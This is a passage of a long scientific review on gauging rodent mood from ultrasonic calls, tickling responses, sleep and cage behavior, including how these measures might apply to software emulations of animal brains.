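# Reading mood from ultrasonic calls, play, sleep and home-cage behavior in rodents and in emulated animals

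## What these mood measures are, and what an emulated animal is

Rats and mice cannot report how they feel, so people who keep them, experiment on them or test psychiatric drugs on them have to infer it from what the animals do. Many standard laboratory tests begin by making the animal uncomfortable. An experimenter lowers a rat into a tank of water, hangs a mouse by its tail or puts it in a brightly lit arena, then times how long it struggles or hides. Other signs can be observed without making the animal uncomfortable. Rats call at pitches above human hearing, wrestle with each other when young, respond to being tickled by a human hand, and sleep and move around their cage in daily patterns that a machine can log for weeks. Each of these behaviors plausibly reflects how well the animal is doing.

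An emulated animal exists only as software. If a computer model of a rodent's brain controlled a simulated voice and body, it might squeak, play and sleep. A newer question is whether those signs would mean what they mean in a living rat.

### Emotion, mood, valence and arousal

An emotion is a short response to an event. For example, a rat that gets a shock to its feet may give a run of 22 kHz calls, which are long calls of nearly constant pitch (about 18 to 32 kHz) that rats make mostly when something threatens or hurts them. A mood lasts longer and has no single cause. A rat that has lived for weeks with damp bedding, odd lighting and unfamiliar cage mates arriving at unpredictable times may come to expect less of everything, including things that never hurt it. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review that builds on the psychologist James Russell's scheme,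 makes much the same distinction for people, describing emotions as being about something and moods as diffuse and prolonged.

Emotions and moods vary in valence, meaning how good or bad the state feels to the animal, and in arousal, meaning how activated the animal is. A young rat chasing a playmate and a rat running from a shock are both highly aroused, but with opposite valence. A rat dozing in the nest after a meal and a sick rat hunched in a corner are both low in arousal, but only the first is comfortable. A lot of the difficulty in this field arises because people usually want to know valence, while arousal is easier to detect, from heart rate, movement or the loudness of a call. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, found that heart and temperature recordings had worked well for detecting the strain of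 experimental procedures, but they knew of no successful use of heart rate variability to detect a positive emotion in rodents.

Saying that an animal "feels" something assumes conscious experience. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a 2025 review, uses "affective states" for states that resemble human ones and that an animal may or may not consciously experience, and keeps "feelings" for the conscious kind. Behavior can help sort an animal's states into better and worse ones without settling whether the animal consciously feels them.

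Calls, responses to tickling and bouts of play last seconds or minutes, so a single recording is better evidence of an emotion than of a mood. Whitham and Miller (2024), in *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals*, acknowledge this about calls in general. To assess mood with these fast measures, a researcher has to repeat them and look for a shift, such as a rat calling less than it did last month in response to the same tickling. Patterns of sleep and home-cage activity build up over days, so their timing is closer to that of mood, but illness, age and the room's lighting also affect them over the same days.

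### What "no imposed stressor" means

A measure imposes no stressor if taking it does not frighten, hurt or deprive the animal. This definition does not cover the earlier experiments that showed what the measure means. Researchers learned what 22 kHz calls mean partly by shocking rats. Jirkof and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 minutes of physical restraint completely suppressed home-cage play in male rats, and other laboratories have calibrated measures on animals that had just lost a fight to a larger resident. Somebody who records calls or play today can rely on that evidence without repeating the experiments, unless the animal is so different that the evidence may not apply, as could be true of an emulated rat.

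Many play experiments rely on rats that have spent time alone or in barren cages, as Jirkof and colleagues point out. Watching the rats play does not harm them, but isolating them beforehand is a deprivation, so a protocol that includes it imposes a stressor.

How invasive a measure is also differs from how much it disturbs the animal. The standard way to tell a rat's sleep stages apart is the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which in rodents requires surgery to fix electrodes to the skull. Once the animal has recovered, the recording can run for weeks without disturbing it. The water tank leaves the skin intact but is plainly stressful. An emulation removes only the need for surgery, because the model's activity is already in the computer's memory, where anyone with access can read it.

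### How to validate a measure of something nobody can see

An indicator has construct validity if it accurately reflects the thing of interest. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, treats this as the essential requirement for any welfare measure, since the thing of interest is a subjective state that observers can only infer. *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful* (2023) sorts most welfare studies into two types: those that validate a new indicator, using manipulations that researchers already know to affect the animal's state, and those that use a well-validated indicator to answer other questions. Researchers can easily confuse the two. If rats in a new kind of cage call more, a researcher might conclude both that the cage is pleasant and that the calls express pleasure, but neither conclusion supports the other.

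Whitham and Miller propose four checks for calls. The calls should differ reliably between conditions the animal prefers and those it avoids, and between conditions that help its survival or fitness and those that harm it. They should also correlate with already validated indicators, and change when researchers stimulate the brain or give drugs that alter affect. The same checks can be used for play or sleep.

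Agreement with an independent test is useful only if the two tests do not share a flaw. Two measures that both depend on a rat's willingness to move will agree about a lame rat, and both may be wrong about its mood. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, a meta-analysis, describes drug responses as the usual gold standard for validation. A drug that changes affect in people should shift the measure in the predicted direction. But side effects can also shift it. A sedative, for example, quiets a rat whether or not it improves the rat's mood. This approach also assumes that the drug affects rats roughly as it affects people.

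Separating shocked rats from unshocked ones is an easy test for a mood measure, which may pass it by detecting arousal alone. A measure is more convincing if it also ranks a barren cage, a standard cage and a large furnished one in the right order, and if it changes more after major surgery than after an injection.

Mason also asks how sensitive and how selective an indicator is, meaning whether it changes when the state changes and whether it stays the same when only something else changes. The review by Jirkof and colleagues gives examples of both kinds of failure. Body weight can stay the same during mild pain or some kinds of restraint, while burrowing and wheel running decline. A mouse may build an elaborate nest because its room is cold. Burrowing can help detect misery, since it declines in many conditions that are probably unpleasant, but most strains burrow so much in ordinary cages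 that nobody knows whether the test could also distinguish a contented animal from one in a neutral state.

Two choice tests provide a standard for judging the faster signs. Both depend more on which option the rat takes than on how vigorously it acts, so their results are less likely to reflect arousal rather than valence.

In the affective bias test, a rat digs for food in bowls filled with different materials. On some days it finds a pellet in one material while in its ordinary state. On other days it finds an identical pellet in a second material after a treatment, such as a dose of a drug. The experimenter then offers both materials together and counts the rat's choices over a series of trials. Because the rewards were equal, a preference for the material from the treatment days suggests that the rat was in a better state when it learned that this material held food, and avoidance suggests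 a worse state. The method suits changes an experimenter can switch on and off between days. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, credit the rat version to Stuart and colleagues.

The judgment bias test measures how an animal responds to an ambiguous cue. In the rat version, which Gencturk and Unal credit to Harding and colleagues, one tone means that pressing a lever will bring food, and another means that pressing will bring a burst of unpleasant noise. After the rat learns both, the experimenter plays tones of intermediate pitch. Whether the rat presses shows whether it is treating the tone as a sign of food or of noise. The noise is a stressor, though Gencturk and Unal note that some bias tests use only rewards. Training can take weeks, which is one reason to want a quicker measure of mood.

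### The parts of an emulated animal

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation can match the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A program trained on thousands of recorded rat calls might call at all the right moments and still be a simulation. An emulated rat would call because its version of the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps trigger calls, had become active for the same reasons as in a living rat. How much a call can reveal about mood depends largely on whether it comes from a simulation or an emulation.

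An emulated animal needs a neuron model, the rule by which each cell turns its inputs into firing. A common simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up the inputs, lets the total drain away over time and fires the cell when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed rules divide the cell into compartments and track its ion channels. The emulation also needs the animal's wiring, or connectome, which researchers trace from electron microscope images of thin brain slices. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the connectome gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, but not how strong each synapse is, how long it takes to act or what electrical properties the cells have. One influential fly model supplies the missing values by giving every neuron the same settings and multiplying each synapse count by a single constant, with a plus sign for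 excitatory connections and a minus sign for inhibitory ones.

An emulation needs chemical modulation as well as wiring, because dopamine, serotonin, neuropeptides and hormones change how whole circuits respond, sometimes for days. It also needs a brain-body interface that turns neural activity into movement and returns sensation to the brain, a simulated body (which for a rat ought to include a larynx), and a simulated world that supplies food, surfaces and company.

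Chemical modulation is probably the most important of these parts for mood, and it is among the least developed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models largely omit it and that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in these brains. A model without slow chemical signals could still produce a burst of activity after an event, which is something like an emotion, but it is harder to see how such a model could sustain a mood for a week.

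### How far the work has come

The most complete models are of very small animals. For the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, models with a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviors. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the startup connected an existing model of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to an existing simulated body, which then walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputed this, mainly because ready-made controllers in the body produced most of the visible behavior. In its own account, Eon claims less than the announcement did and acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

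Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the HHMI Janelia research campus and other collaborators. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, people were using it to play video games. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations with public code, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Researchers expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026).

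A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Models so far cover parts of it, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. After the March demonstration, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross says in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the team is still gathering the wiring and activity data. Data seem to be a tighter constraint than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain model would need one or two terabytes of memory and a processing speed that a single modern chip can reach, whereas images of the whole brain at synaptic detail would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

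Zanichelli and colleagues assess progress on five species, and the rat is not among them. This matters for the choice of measure because the first emulated rodent will probably be a mouse, while most of what researchers know about calls and mood comes from rats. Jirkof and colleagues report that researchers analyzing mouse calls had found no frequency or pattern that clearly separates good states from bad ones.

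### Sandberg's principle of analogy

In 2014, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, proposed a rule for treating emulated animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, he regards their moral status as uncertain and argues by analogy with the original animal. The core of his rule, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that people should assume an emulation may have whatever mental life its original had, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg reasons that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be safe. In practice, that might mean using virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

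In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) relays the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the particular electrical and chemical workings of living neurons. If so, a model that copies only the cells and their connections might feel nothing. Sandberg's rule still applies as long as this argument leaves real doubt, because the rule concerns only the mental properties a system could have. It is less clear how much of a brain a model must reproduce before the rule applies. Mineault states flatly that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious.

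A keeper who wants to spare an emulated rat pain also needs a way to tell when it is in pain, which the principle doesn't provide. One of Sandberg's remedies, leaving out the pain system, would make this harder. It would remove one of the things that drive 22 kHz calls, so the rat's silence would be poor evidence of comfort. Shocking an emulated rat to check that its calls still mean what they do in a living rat would go against the principle.

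## Recording ultrasonic calls and tracing how the rat makes them

An ultrasonic call starts with chemical signals in the rat's brain and ends as a saved recording, and several stages in between can alter the recording without any change in the rat's mood. Researchers have studied the brain chemistry and the larynx directly in rats, but most of what they know about the neural circuits connecting the two comes from mice.

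### The chemicals that start a call

*Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* (Brudzynski, 2021) attributes the two kinds of adult rat call to two sets of nerve fibers that run forward from the brainstem. Fibers from the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus release acetylcholine and start 22 kHz calls, while those from the ventral tegmental area release dopamine and start 50 kHz calls.

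The evidence comes mainly from injecting drugs into rats' brains. Rats gave 22 kHz calls, crouched and froze when experimenters injected many points along the acetylcholine fibers with drugs that mimic acetylcholine. They gave 50 kHz calls and moved about more when experimenters stimulated dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in reward. In both cases, larger doses produced more calls, and a drug that blocks the matching receptor counteracted the effect. Injections of noradrenaline, serotonin, nicotine or orexin changed calling that was already under way but did not start it.

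The dopamine and acetylcholine systems oppose each other, though unevenly. A dopamine drug reduces the 22 kHz calls triggered by an acetylcholine drug, but blocking dopamine alone does not trigger them. Strong acetylcholine stimulation also leads to a later rebound burst of 50 kHz calls, which is larger when the initial 22 kHz response was larger. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, abolishes this burst. A recording that begins shortly after something unpleasant might therefore pick up 50 kHz calls from the rebound.

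Brudzynski is the main proponent of this account, and part of the argument is circular. Because larger doses produced more calls, the review concludes that the strength of an emotion is proportional to the amount of transmitter released. This assumes that the number of calls measures the strength of the emotion. The injections do show that each chemical can start its own kind of call, so an emulated rat without dopamine and acetylcholine would lack the usual triggers for both kinds.

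### From the midbrain to the breath

The commands to call converge on the periaqueductal gray. *Characterization of Ultrasonic Vocalization-Modulated Neurons in Rat Motor Cortex* (Sharif, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in rats and mice in which activating this region produced ultrasonic calls and inhibiting it blocked them. Other brain regions adjust its output to the situation. *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization* (Michael, Goffinet and colleagues, 2020) identified neurons in the preoptic area of the mouse hypothalamus that set off calls even when no other mouse was around. The study also found that activating a group of neurons in the amygdala briefly stopped mice from calling without disrupting their other social behavior.

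The motor cortex probably refines calls more than it starts them. Sharif and colleagues recorded 2,026 neurons in the rat motor cortex and found that 632 changed their firing around the time of a call, but only 48 of those responded differently to flat and frequency-modulated calls. Mice that lack most of their cortex still produce calls that seem normal, although a later analysis with a neural network found differences.

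The command passes from the midbrain to the nucleus retroambiguus, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem that connects to the motor neurons for the larynx and abdominal muscles. In *Brainstem control of vocalization and its coordination with respiration*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) silenced the cells there that are active when male mice court females. All six mice stopped calling to females and did not squeak when the experimenters pinched their tails, though they still tried to escape from foot shocks. Activating the same cells closed the vocal folds and produced a call about 39 milliseconds later, and longer activation produced longer calls.

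Veerakumar, Head and Krasnow (2023), in *A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice*, traced much of this control to about 160 neurons. The more strongly they activated these neurons, the louder the mice called, with no consistent change in pitch. After they destroyed about 90% of the neurons, male mice spent as much time with a female as before but hardly called. An animal can evidently lose its voice without losing social interest, so a low call count alone doesn't show that the interest is gone.

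Rodents call while breathing out, and breathing sets the rhythm of their calls. Park and colleagues found that the preBötzinger complex, the circuit that generates each in-breath, inhibits the nucleus retroambiguus, which contains cells that drive calling. When they activated these cells continuously for two seconds, the mice gave a string of calls with normal breaths in between. When they weakened the inhibition, calling and breathing were no longer coordinated. *The breath shape controls intonation of mouse vocalizations* describes another brainstem circuit, the intermediate reticular oscillator, that changes how fast the mouse exhales during a call. In most of the ten mouse call types, pitch rose and fell with the speed of the exhaled air.

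It is uncertain how far these details apply to rats. Rats probably use the same relay, because in earlier work that Park and colleagues cite, damage to the nucleus retroambiguus in anesthetized rats suppressed the calls that stimulating the periaqueductal gray would otherwise produce. That finding does not establish whether about 160 cells also control loudness in a rat.

### The whistle in the larynx

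Lenell, Broadfoot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* that motor neurons in a neighboring cluster, the nucleus ambiguus, reach the larynx through two branches of the vagus nerve. To make an ultrasonic call, the vocal folds close, leaving a small gap between the cartilages behind them, and the breathing muscles push air through it. A thin jet of air hits the inner wall of the thyroid cartilage, and sound waves travel back up the jet and lock its ripples into a steady rhythm. This produces a whistle, whereas a human voice or a rat's audible squeak comes from vibrating vocal folds.

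Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication in mice*, tested this by blowing air through larynges they had removed from rats. All ten whistled when the folds were closed, and only one did when they were open. The pitch follows a simple formula:

*f* = *n* × *u* / *x*

Here *f* is the frequency, *u* the speed of the jet, *x* the distance from the gap to the wall, and *n* a whole number that identifies which of several stable whistles the jet produces. A simulation of airflow through one rat's larynx gave a speed of 36.5 meters per second and a distance of 0.76 millimeters. With *n* = 1, these values give a frequency of about 48 kHz, well inside the range of 50 kHz calls. Over the same distance, a jet of about 17 meters per second would whistle at 22 kHz.

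The breathing muscles raise the air pressure, which speeds up the jet. In Håkansson and colleagues' model, the cricothyroid muscle increases the distance the jet travels to the wall, which lowers the pitch, and the thyroarytenoid muscle mostly switches the whistle on and off. Many combinations of pressure and muscle force give the same pitch, so a researcher can't work out the brain's commands from a recording alone.

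Anatomy affects pitch too. A change of 0.18 millimeters in the distance the air jet travels to the wall of the larynx can shift a call by 10 kHz, even when muscle activity stays the same. If one strain of rat calls at a higher pitch than another, the cause may be the shape of its larynx. The sudden jumps in pitch that help researchers sort calls into types are hard to trace to the brain because they occur without a matching change in muscle activity or air pressure. Håkansson and colleagues attribute them to the jet switching from one stable whistle to another.

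### Making the recording

A typical setup has an ultrasonic microphone above the cage. Murata, Ikedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats*, hung theirs from the ceiling of a soundproof box, above the rats' home cage. *In-depth behavioral characterization of a rat model of Schaaf-Yang syndrome*, a study of rat pups, placed the microphone at a height of 30 centimeters and lined the container with paper towels to reduce noise. The microphone's position matters because ultrasound is directional and weakens with distance, humidity and obstacles (*Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats*). The microphone may barely pick up calls from a rat inside a plastic shelter. If its height changes between sessions, the loudness of calls can't be compared between them.

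The recorder has to sample the sound at more than twice the highest frequency it needs to capture. With fewer than two samples per cycle, a high tone produces the same numbers as a lower one. If a recorder took 96,000 samples per second, a 70 kHz call would show up at 26 kHz (96 minus 70) unless a filter removed it first, so a call that suggests a good mood would fall in the band for 22 kHz calls. Many laboratories sample at 250 kHz, which covers sounds up to 125 kHz, and some go higher.

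At 300 kHz and 16 bits (2 bytes) per sample, one microphone generates about 52 gigabytes a day (300,000 × 2 × 86,400 bytes). Four microphones running for a week would fill nearly 1.5 terabytes. Someone who wants to follow mood over weeks must buy the storage, record for short periods at fixed times, or keep only the stretches in which a program detects calls. The last option saves the most space, but any calls the program misses are lost.

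Software then turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and loudness shown as brightness. It cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and measures the frequencies in each. A longer window separates nearby pitches better but blurs rapid changes. Anis, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable and Efficient Detection Pipeline for Rodent Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, used 10-millisecond windows, which can separate pitches 100 Hz apart. That suits a 22 kHz call lasting a second or more. A 50 kHz call may last only 20 milliseconds, so studying its shape requires shorter windows. *Deep learning algorithms reveal increased social activity in rats* used 3.2-millisecond windows with 90% overlap.

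### Finding the calls

People can mark calls on a spectrogram by eye, but this is slow, and two people may mark the same recording differently. Most laboratories now start with a program. DeepSqueak uses a neural network trained on examples, while USVSEG uses conventional signal processing to pick out calls and follow their pitch. Anis and colleagues built ContourUSV, which cleans up the spectrogram and outlines the bright shapes that remain. They compared it with DeepSqueak, USVSEG and a fourth program, JTM, on recordings that people had already marked.

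In this test, precision is the share of program-labeled calling time that people had also labeled as calling. Recall is the share of human-labeled calling time that the program found. The table gives precision, then recall, for rats.

| Program | Fear training with foot shocks | Same cage later, no shocks | USVSEG's own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSqueak | 0.23 / 0.97 | 0.17 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.00 |
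| USVSEG | 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| ContourUSV | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| JTM | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.22 | 0.98 / 0.24 |

ContourUSV did best overall on recordings from its developers' own university, and USVSEG did best on the collection published with it. We can't infer much from either result about how the programs would do in a third laboratory. ContourUSV processed the fear recordings in 6 minutes, while USVSEG took more than five hours. ContourUSV's developers designed it for distress calls, and when they tested only the 22 kHz calls in the USVSEG collection, the two programs performed almost equally well. ContourUSV therefore seems to be weaker on 50 kHz calls, which matter most for detecting good mood.

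DeepSqueak had low precision on the rats in the USVSEG collection, where it labeled about 94% of the silent time as calling. That would make it useless on its own. Yet Murata and colleagues, who checked its output by hand, report that it found 439 of 443 trills, a kind of 50 kHz call with rapid, regular swings in pitch. The results may differ partly because of the settings and the scoring, which penalizes a program for drawing a box wider than the call. Both results suggest that DeepSqueak misses few calls and that somebody has to remove its false detections.

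Errors do the most harm when they vary with the treatment under study. For example, if an illness makes rats call more softly, a detector that misses some quiet calls will make it look as though they call less often. The detector used in *Brain-immune interactions generate pathogen-specific sickness states* was trained on 40,974 labeled sounds but was still inconsistent on quiet calls, so the researchers marked those by hand.

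Cage noise can instead inflate the count. Murata and colleagues had to remove the sounds of rats walking and drinking from DeepSqueak's detections. A stimulant that makes rats run around will increase these sounds, and if the program counts them as calls, the drug will appear to improve the rats' mood. The best protection is to hand-mark a sample of recordings from every treatment group, preferably without knowing which group each recording came from, and check that the program's error rates are similar across groups.

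### Sorting calls by pitch, length and shape

The two main types of adult rat call are fairly easy to tell apart. Lenell and colleagues describe 22 kHz calls as lasting 0.5 to 3 seconds and varying by only 1 to 4 kHz in pitch. A 50 kHz call lasts roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, so a call near the boundary in pitch is usually still easy to classify by its length.

Young rats' calls do not fit neatly into the 22 kHz and 50 kHz categories. Brudzynski describes an experiment in which the same foot shock produced typical 22 kHz calls in adults, similar calls at about 30 kHz in juveniles, and calls averaging 40 or 66 kHz in infants. A program that sorted calls by pitch alone would group an infant's response to pain with the 50 kHz calls.

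Researchers disagree about how to divide the 50 kHz calls further. One widely used scheme has 14 types, while many studies only separate flat calls from frequency-modulated ones. Even that split needs an arbitrary cutoff. Sharif and colleagues, for example, counted a call as flat if its pitch varied by less than 15 kHz. *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*, published in June 2026, notes that there is still no definitive classification and that new types keep appearing.

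Two months later, Murata and colleagues added one. They recorded pairs of male rats before and after giving them chocolate, measured 11 features of each of 7,909 calls, such as length and slope, and trained a statistical model to tell the "before" calls from the "after" calls. The model helped them identify a call at about 40 kHz whose pitch rises and then falls, which the rats gave mainly while eating chocolate. The model was 83% accurate, but it was just as accurate after the researchers shuffled the labels, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the calls differ. A better measure is how often the model ranks a random "after" call above a random "before" call. It did so 78% of the time with the real labels and 51% of the time, about chance, with shuffled ones. The acoustic difference is real, though the model on its own often misclassifies individual calls.

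Until researchers agree on how to define fine call subtypes, counts of them from different laboratories are hard to compare. Counts of flat and frequency-modulated calls are easier to compare if each study states the cutoff it used to separate the two. Keeping the original recordings also lets researchers sort the calls again under a different scheme.

### Working out which rat called

A single microphone over a group records calls but doesn't identify which animal made them. Murata and colleagues kept their rats in pairs because rats call more in company, so they could not assign the calls to individuals. If one rat in a pair is thriving and the other is miserable, their combined call count may look normal.

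Recording one rat at a time makes it certain which rat is calling, but it changes the situation. Sharif and colleagues put a female in with each male to get him to call, then analyzed only the minutes after they had removed her, when many males kept calling. Their analysis therefore covers only how males call after a female has left.

Researchers can locate a caller by comparing when the sound reaches each of several microphones. A call that travels 10 centimeters farther to one microphone than to another arrives about 0.3 milliseconds later, which is nearly 90 samples at a 300 kHz sampling rate. Animals that are close together produce similar arrival-time differences, so the caller is hardest to identify when rats wrestle with their heads together. *What do mammals have to say about the neurobiology of acoustic communication?* recounts that researchers had long attributed courtship calls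 in mice to males alone, until sound localization showed that females call as well.

### Why mouse calls need a different scheme

Mice divide their calls differently from rats. According to *From Mating to Milk Access*, a review of mouse communication, they use ultrasonic calls at about 30 to 90 kHz mainly in courtship and between mothers and pups. They tend to make sounds that people can hear when a predator attacks, a person handles them or a male pursues an unwilling female. Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls* that squeaks and ultrasonic calls go with different patterns of activity in the nucleus retroambiguus. A researcher may therefore learn more from whether a mouse squeaks or calls ultrasonically than from any division among its ultrasonic calls.

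Some papers apply the rat scheme to mice as well. In *Stress-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalization in Laboratory Rats and Mice*, Venkatraman, Bretl and colleagues (2024) write that adults of both species give calls of about 22 kHz in unpleasant situations and about 50 kHz in pleasant ones. Their survey gives little support for this in mice. Of the 148 studies they reviewed, 121 used only rats and 25 used only mice, and the mouse studies mostly involved separating pups from their mothers or isolating animals. In the experiments they describe, physical restraint reduced the number of 50 kHz calls in rats, but it made mice of a common laboratory strain give more ultrasonic calls, and louder ones. Treating high-pitched calls as a sign of pleasure would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that those mice enjoyed being restrained.

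Recording programs set up for rats often filter out everything below 18 or 20 kHz to exclude noise, which also removes most of a mouse's squeaks. A mouse in pain could therefore squeak throughout a session and be counted as silent.

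## Using 50 kHz calls and tickling to gauge positive mood

A rat sitting quietly in its cage may give only a few 50 kHz calls a minute, so a decline would be hard to notice. Tickling prompts the calls in a session of two minutes or less, which lets a researcher compare rats or follow one rat from week to week. Both comparisons assume that rats call more when they enjoy the tickling more. The evidence for this is good in one narrow setting and much weaker elsewhere.

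### How to tickle a rat

The neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf introduced tickling in 2000 to imitate how young rats wrestle. In *Rat tickling*, LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017) reviewed 56 experiments that used tickling and found that nearly half kept to the original timing. The experimenter puts the rat in a test cage, waits 15 seconds, tickles it for 15 seconds, and repeats this cycle for two minutes. The experimenter runs these sessions on at least four days.

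During each bout, the experimenter moves their fingers over the rat's nape and back, then flips the rat onto its back and holds it there for a few seconds while tickling its belly. Researchers call this flip and hold a "pin". The touch is firm and fast because rats play roughly.

Playful handling is a newer version of tickling that gives the rat more control over the interaction. *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats* (Bombail, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a handler who first offers the back of the hand to sniff, then tickles and chases the rat with sudden changes of pace. In a 30-second session, the hand touches the rat for about 24 seconds and moves through the bedding for the rest, as an approaching playmate might. Every rat should get about the same amount of touching, because touch itself affects how much rats call.

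Rats may need several days to start liking tickling. *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* (Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues, 2025) reports that adolescent rats avoided the hand and rarely gave 50 kHz calls on the first day, but were calling by day 5 and called more up to day 10. The experimenters tickled a rat only after it stood up with both front paws against the wall, so the rat could in effect ask for more. A low call count in a first session may reflect wariness of hands as much as dislike of tickling.

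Of the published experiments in LaFollette and colleagues' review, 57% used only males, 68% used rats younger than six weeks, and 55% kept the rats alone. Living alone is itself a deprivation, and it makes young rats call more when tickled.

### The comparison with laughter

Panksepp and Burgdorf put a question mark after "laughter" in the title of their first paper on tickling. Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012) are firmer in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, where they consider it realistic to suppose that 50 kHz calls and human laughter are homologous, meaning that they share an evolutionary origin. They cite findings that rats call during play and before mating, call less when something unpleasant happens, and find recordings of the calls rewarding. They also cite evidence that rats call more when given drugs that act on dopamine and opioid receptors and that people tend to find pleasant.

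All of this links the calls to reward, but it would be equally true if the calls were invitations to play or signs of eagerness, which need not be laughter.

If rats' 50 kHz calls worked like human ticklish laughter, counting them would not show whether a rat enjoyed being tickled. People laugh when tickled whether or not they like it. Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, cite studies in which neither laughter nor the Duchenne smile, which also creases the eyes, distinguished people who enjoyed being tickled from people who did not.

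### Checking the calls against choice tests

Rygula and colleagues gave 26 male rats a version of the judgment bias test with two levers. Pressing one lever after one tone brought sugar water, and pressing the other after a second tone prevented an electric shock. On two consecutive days, the experimenters held each rat on its back for 30 seconds, tickling it on one day and only holding it on the other. Immediately afterward, they played the two familiar tones, and also played a tone of intermediate pitch ten times. They counted pressing the sugar lever after the intermediate tone as optimistic.

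Across all 26 rats, tickling made no significant difference to optimism. The researchers then divided the rats into a noisier half, which gave more than 21 calls in the session and averaged 60, and a quieter half, which averaged 5. The noisier rats were more optimistic after tickling than after being held, and more optimistic than the quieter rats. A test of whether tickling affected the two halves differently gave p = 0.018. Responses to the familiar tones did not change, so the noisier rats were not simply pressing the sugar lever more often.

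The paper's title claims more than this. An effect that shows up only after the researchers divide the rats by their calls is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole group. Splitting the group in half also treats a rat that called 22 times the same as the one that called 134 times, so the experiment can't show whether optimism increases steadily with calling. Repeating the experiment requires shocking the rats during training.

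Hinchcliffe and colleagues directly tested the steady relationship between calls and mood, using the affective bias test on 16 male Lister Hooded rats. The experimenter tickled each rat for 30 seconds before two of its four training sessions and recorded its calls. Before the other two sessions, the rat went through a control procedure. In the choice test, the rats overall preferred the digging material from the tickling sessions (p = 0.0003), though some did so much more strongly than others. Rats that had called more tended to have a stronger preference, with a correlation of 0.89.

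With 16 animals, that figure needs a margin of error. The standard method converts the correlation *r* into a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

For *r* = 0.89, *z* is 1.42. Its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.277 for 16 rats, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.88 to 1.97, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.71 to 0.96. Squaring these limits gives the share of the variation in preference that is associated with variation in calling, about 50% to 92%. The relationship is strong even at the bottom of that range, but in a group this small, two or three extreme rats could have raised the correlation.

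Arousal alone is unlikely to explain the preference, because bad states are often arousing too, and in this test they make rats avoid the material paired with them. Hinchcliffe and colleagues support this with validation work from their own group, so a check from another laboratory would be more useful than another study from theirs.

A week later they timed how quickly each rat approached the experimenter's hand, which other researchers have used as a sign that rats find tickling rewarding. Rats that called more tended to approach sooner, but the correlation was not significant (−0.42, p = 0.11). Neither was the correlation between approach time and preference (−0.47, p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that approach may not be a very sensitive measure of pleasure. That may be right, but the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.76 to 0.10, so the experiment was too small to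 rule out a fairly strong link between calling and approach.

Calls tracked preference closely in these sixteen males of one strain, but we don't know whether the same holds for females, other strains or rats of other ages. The correlation also compares rats with each other, so it can't establish that a rat enjoys tickling less when its own calling drops.

### A larger experiment with fewer pins

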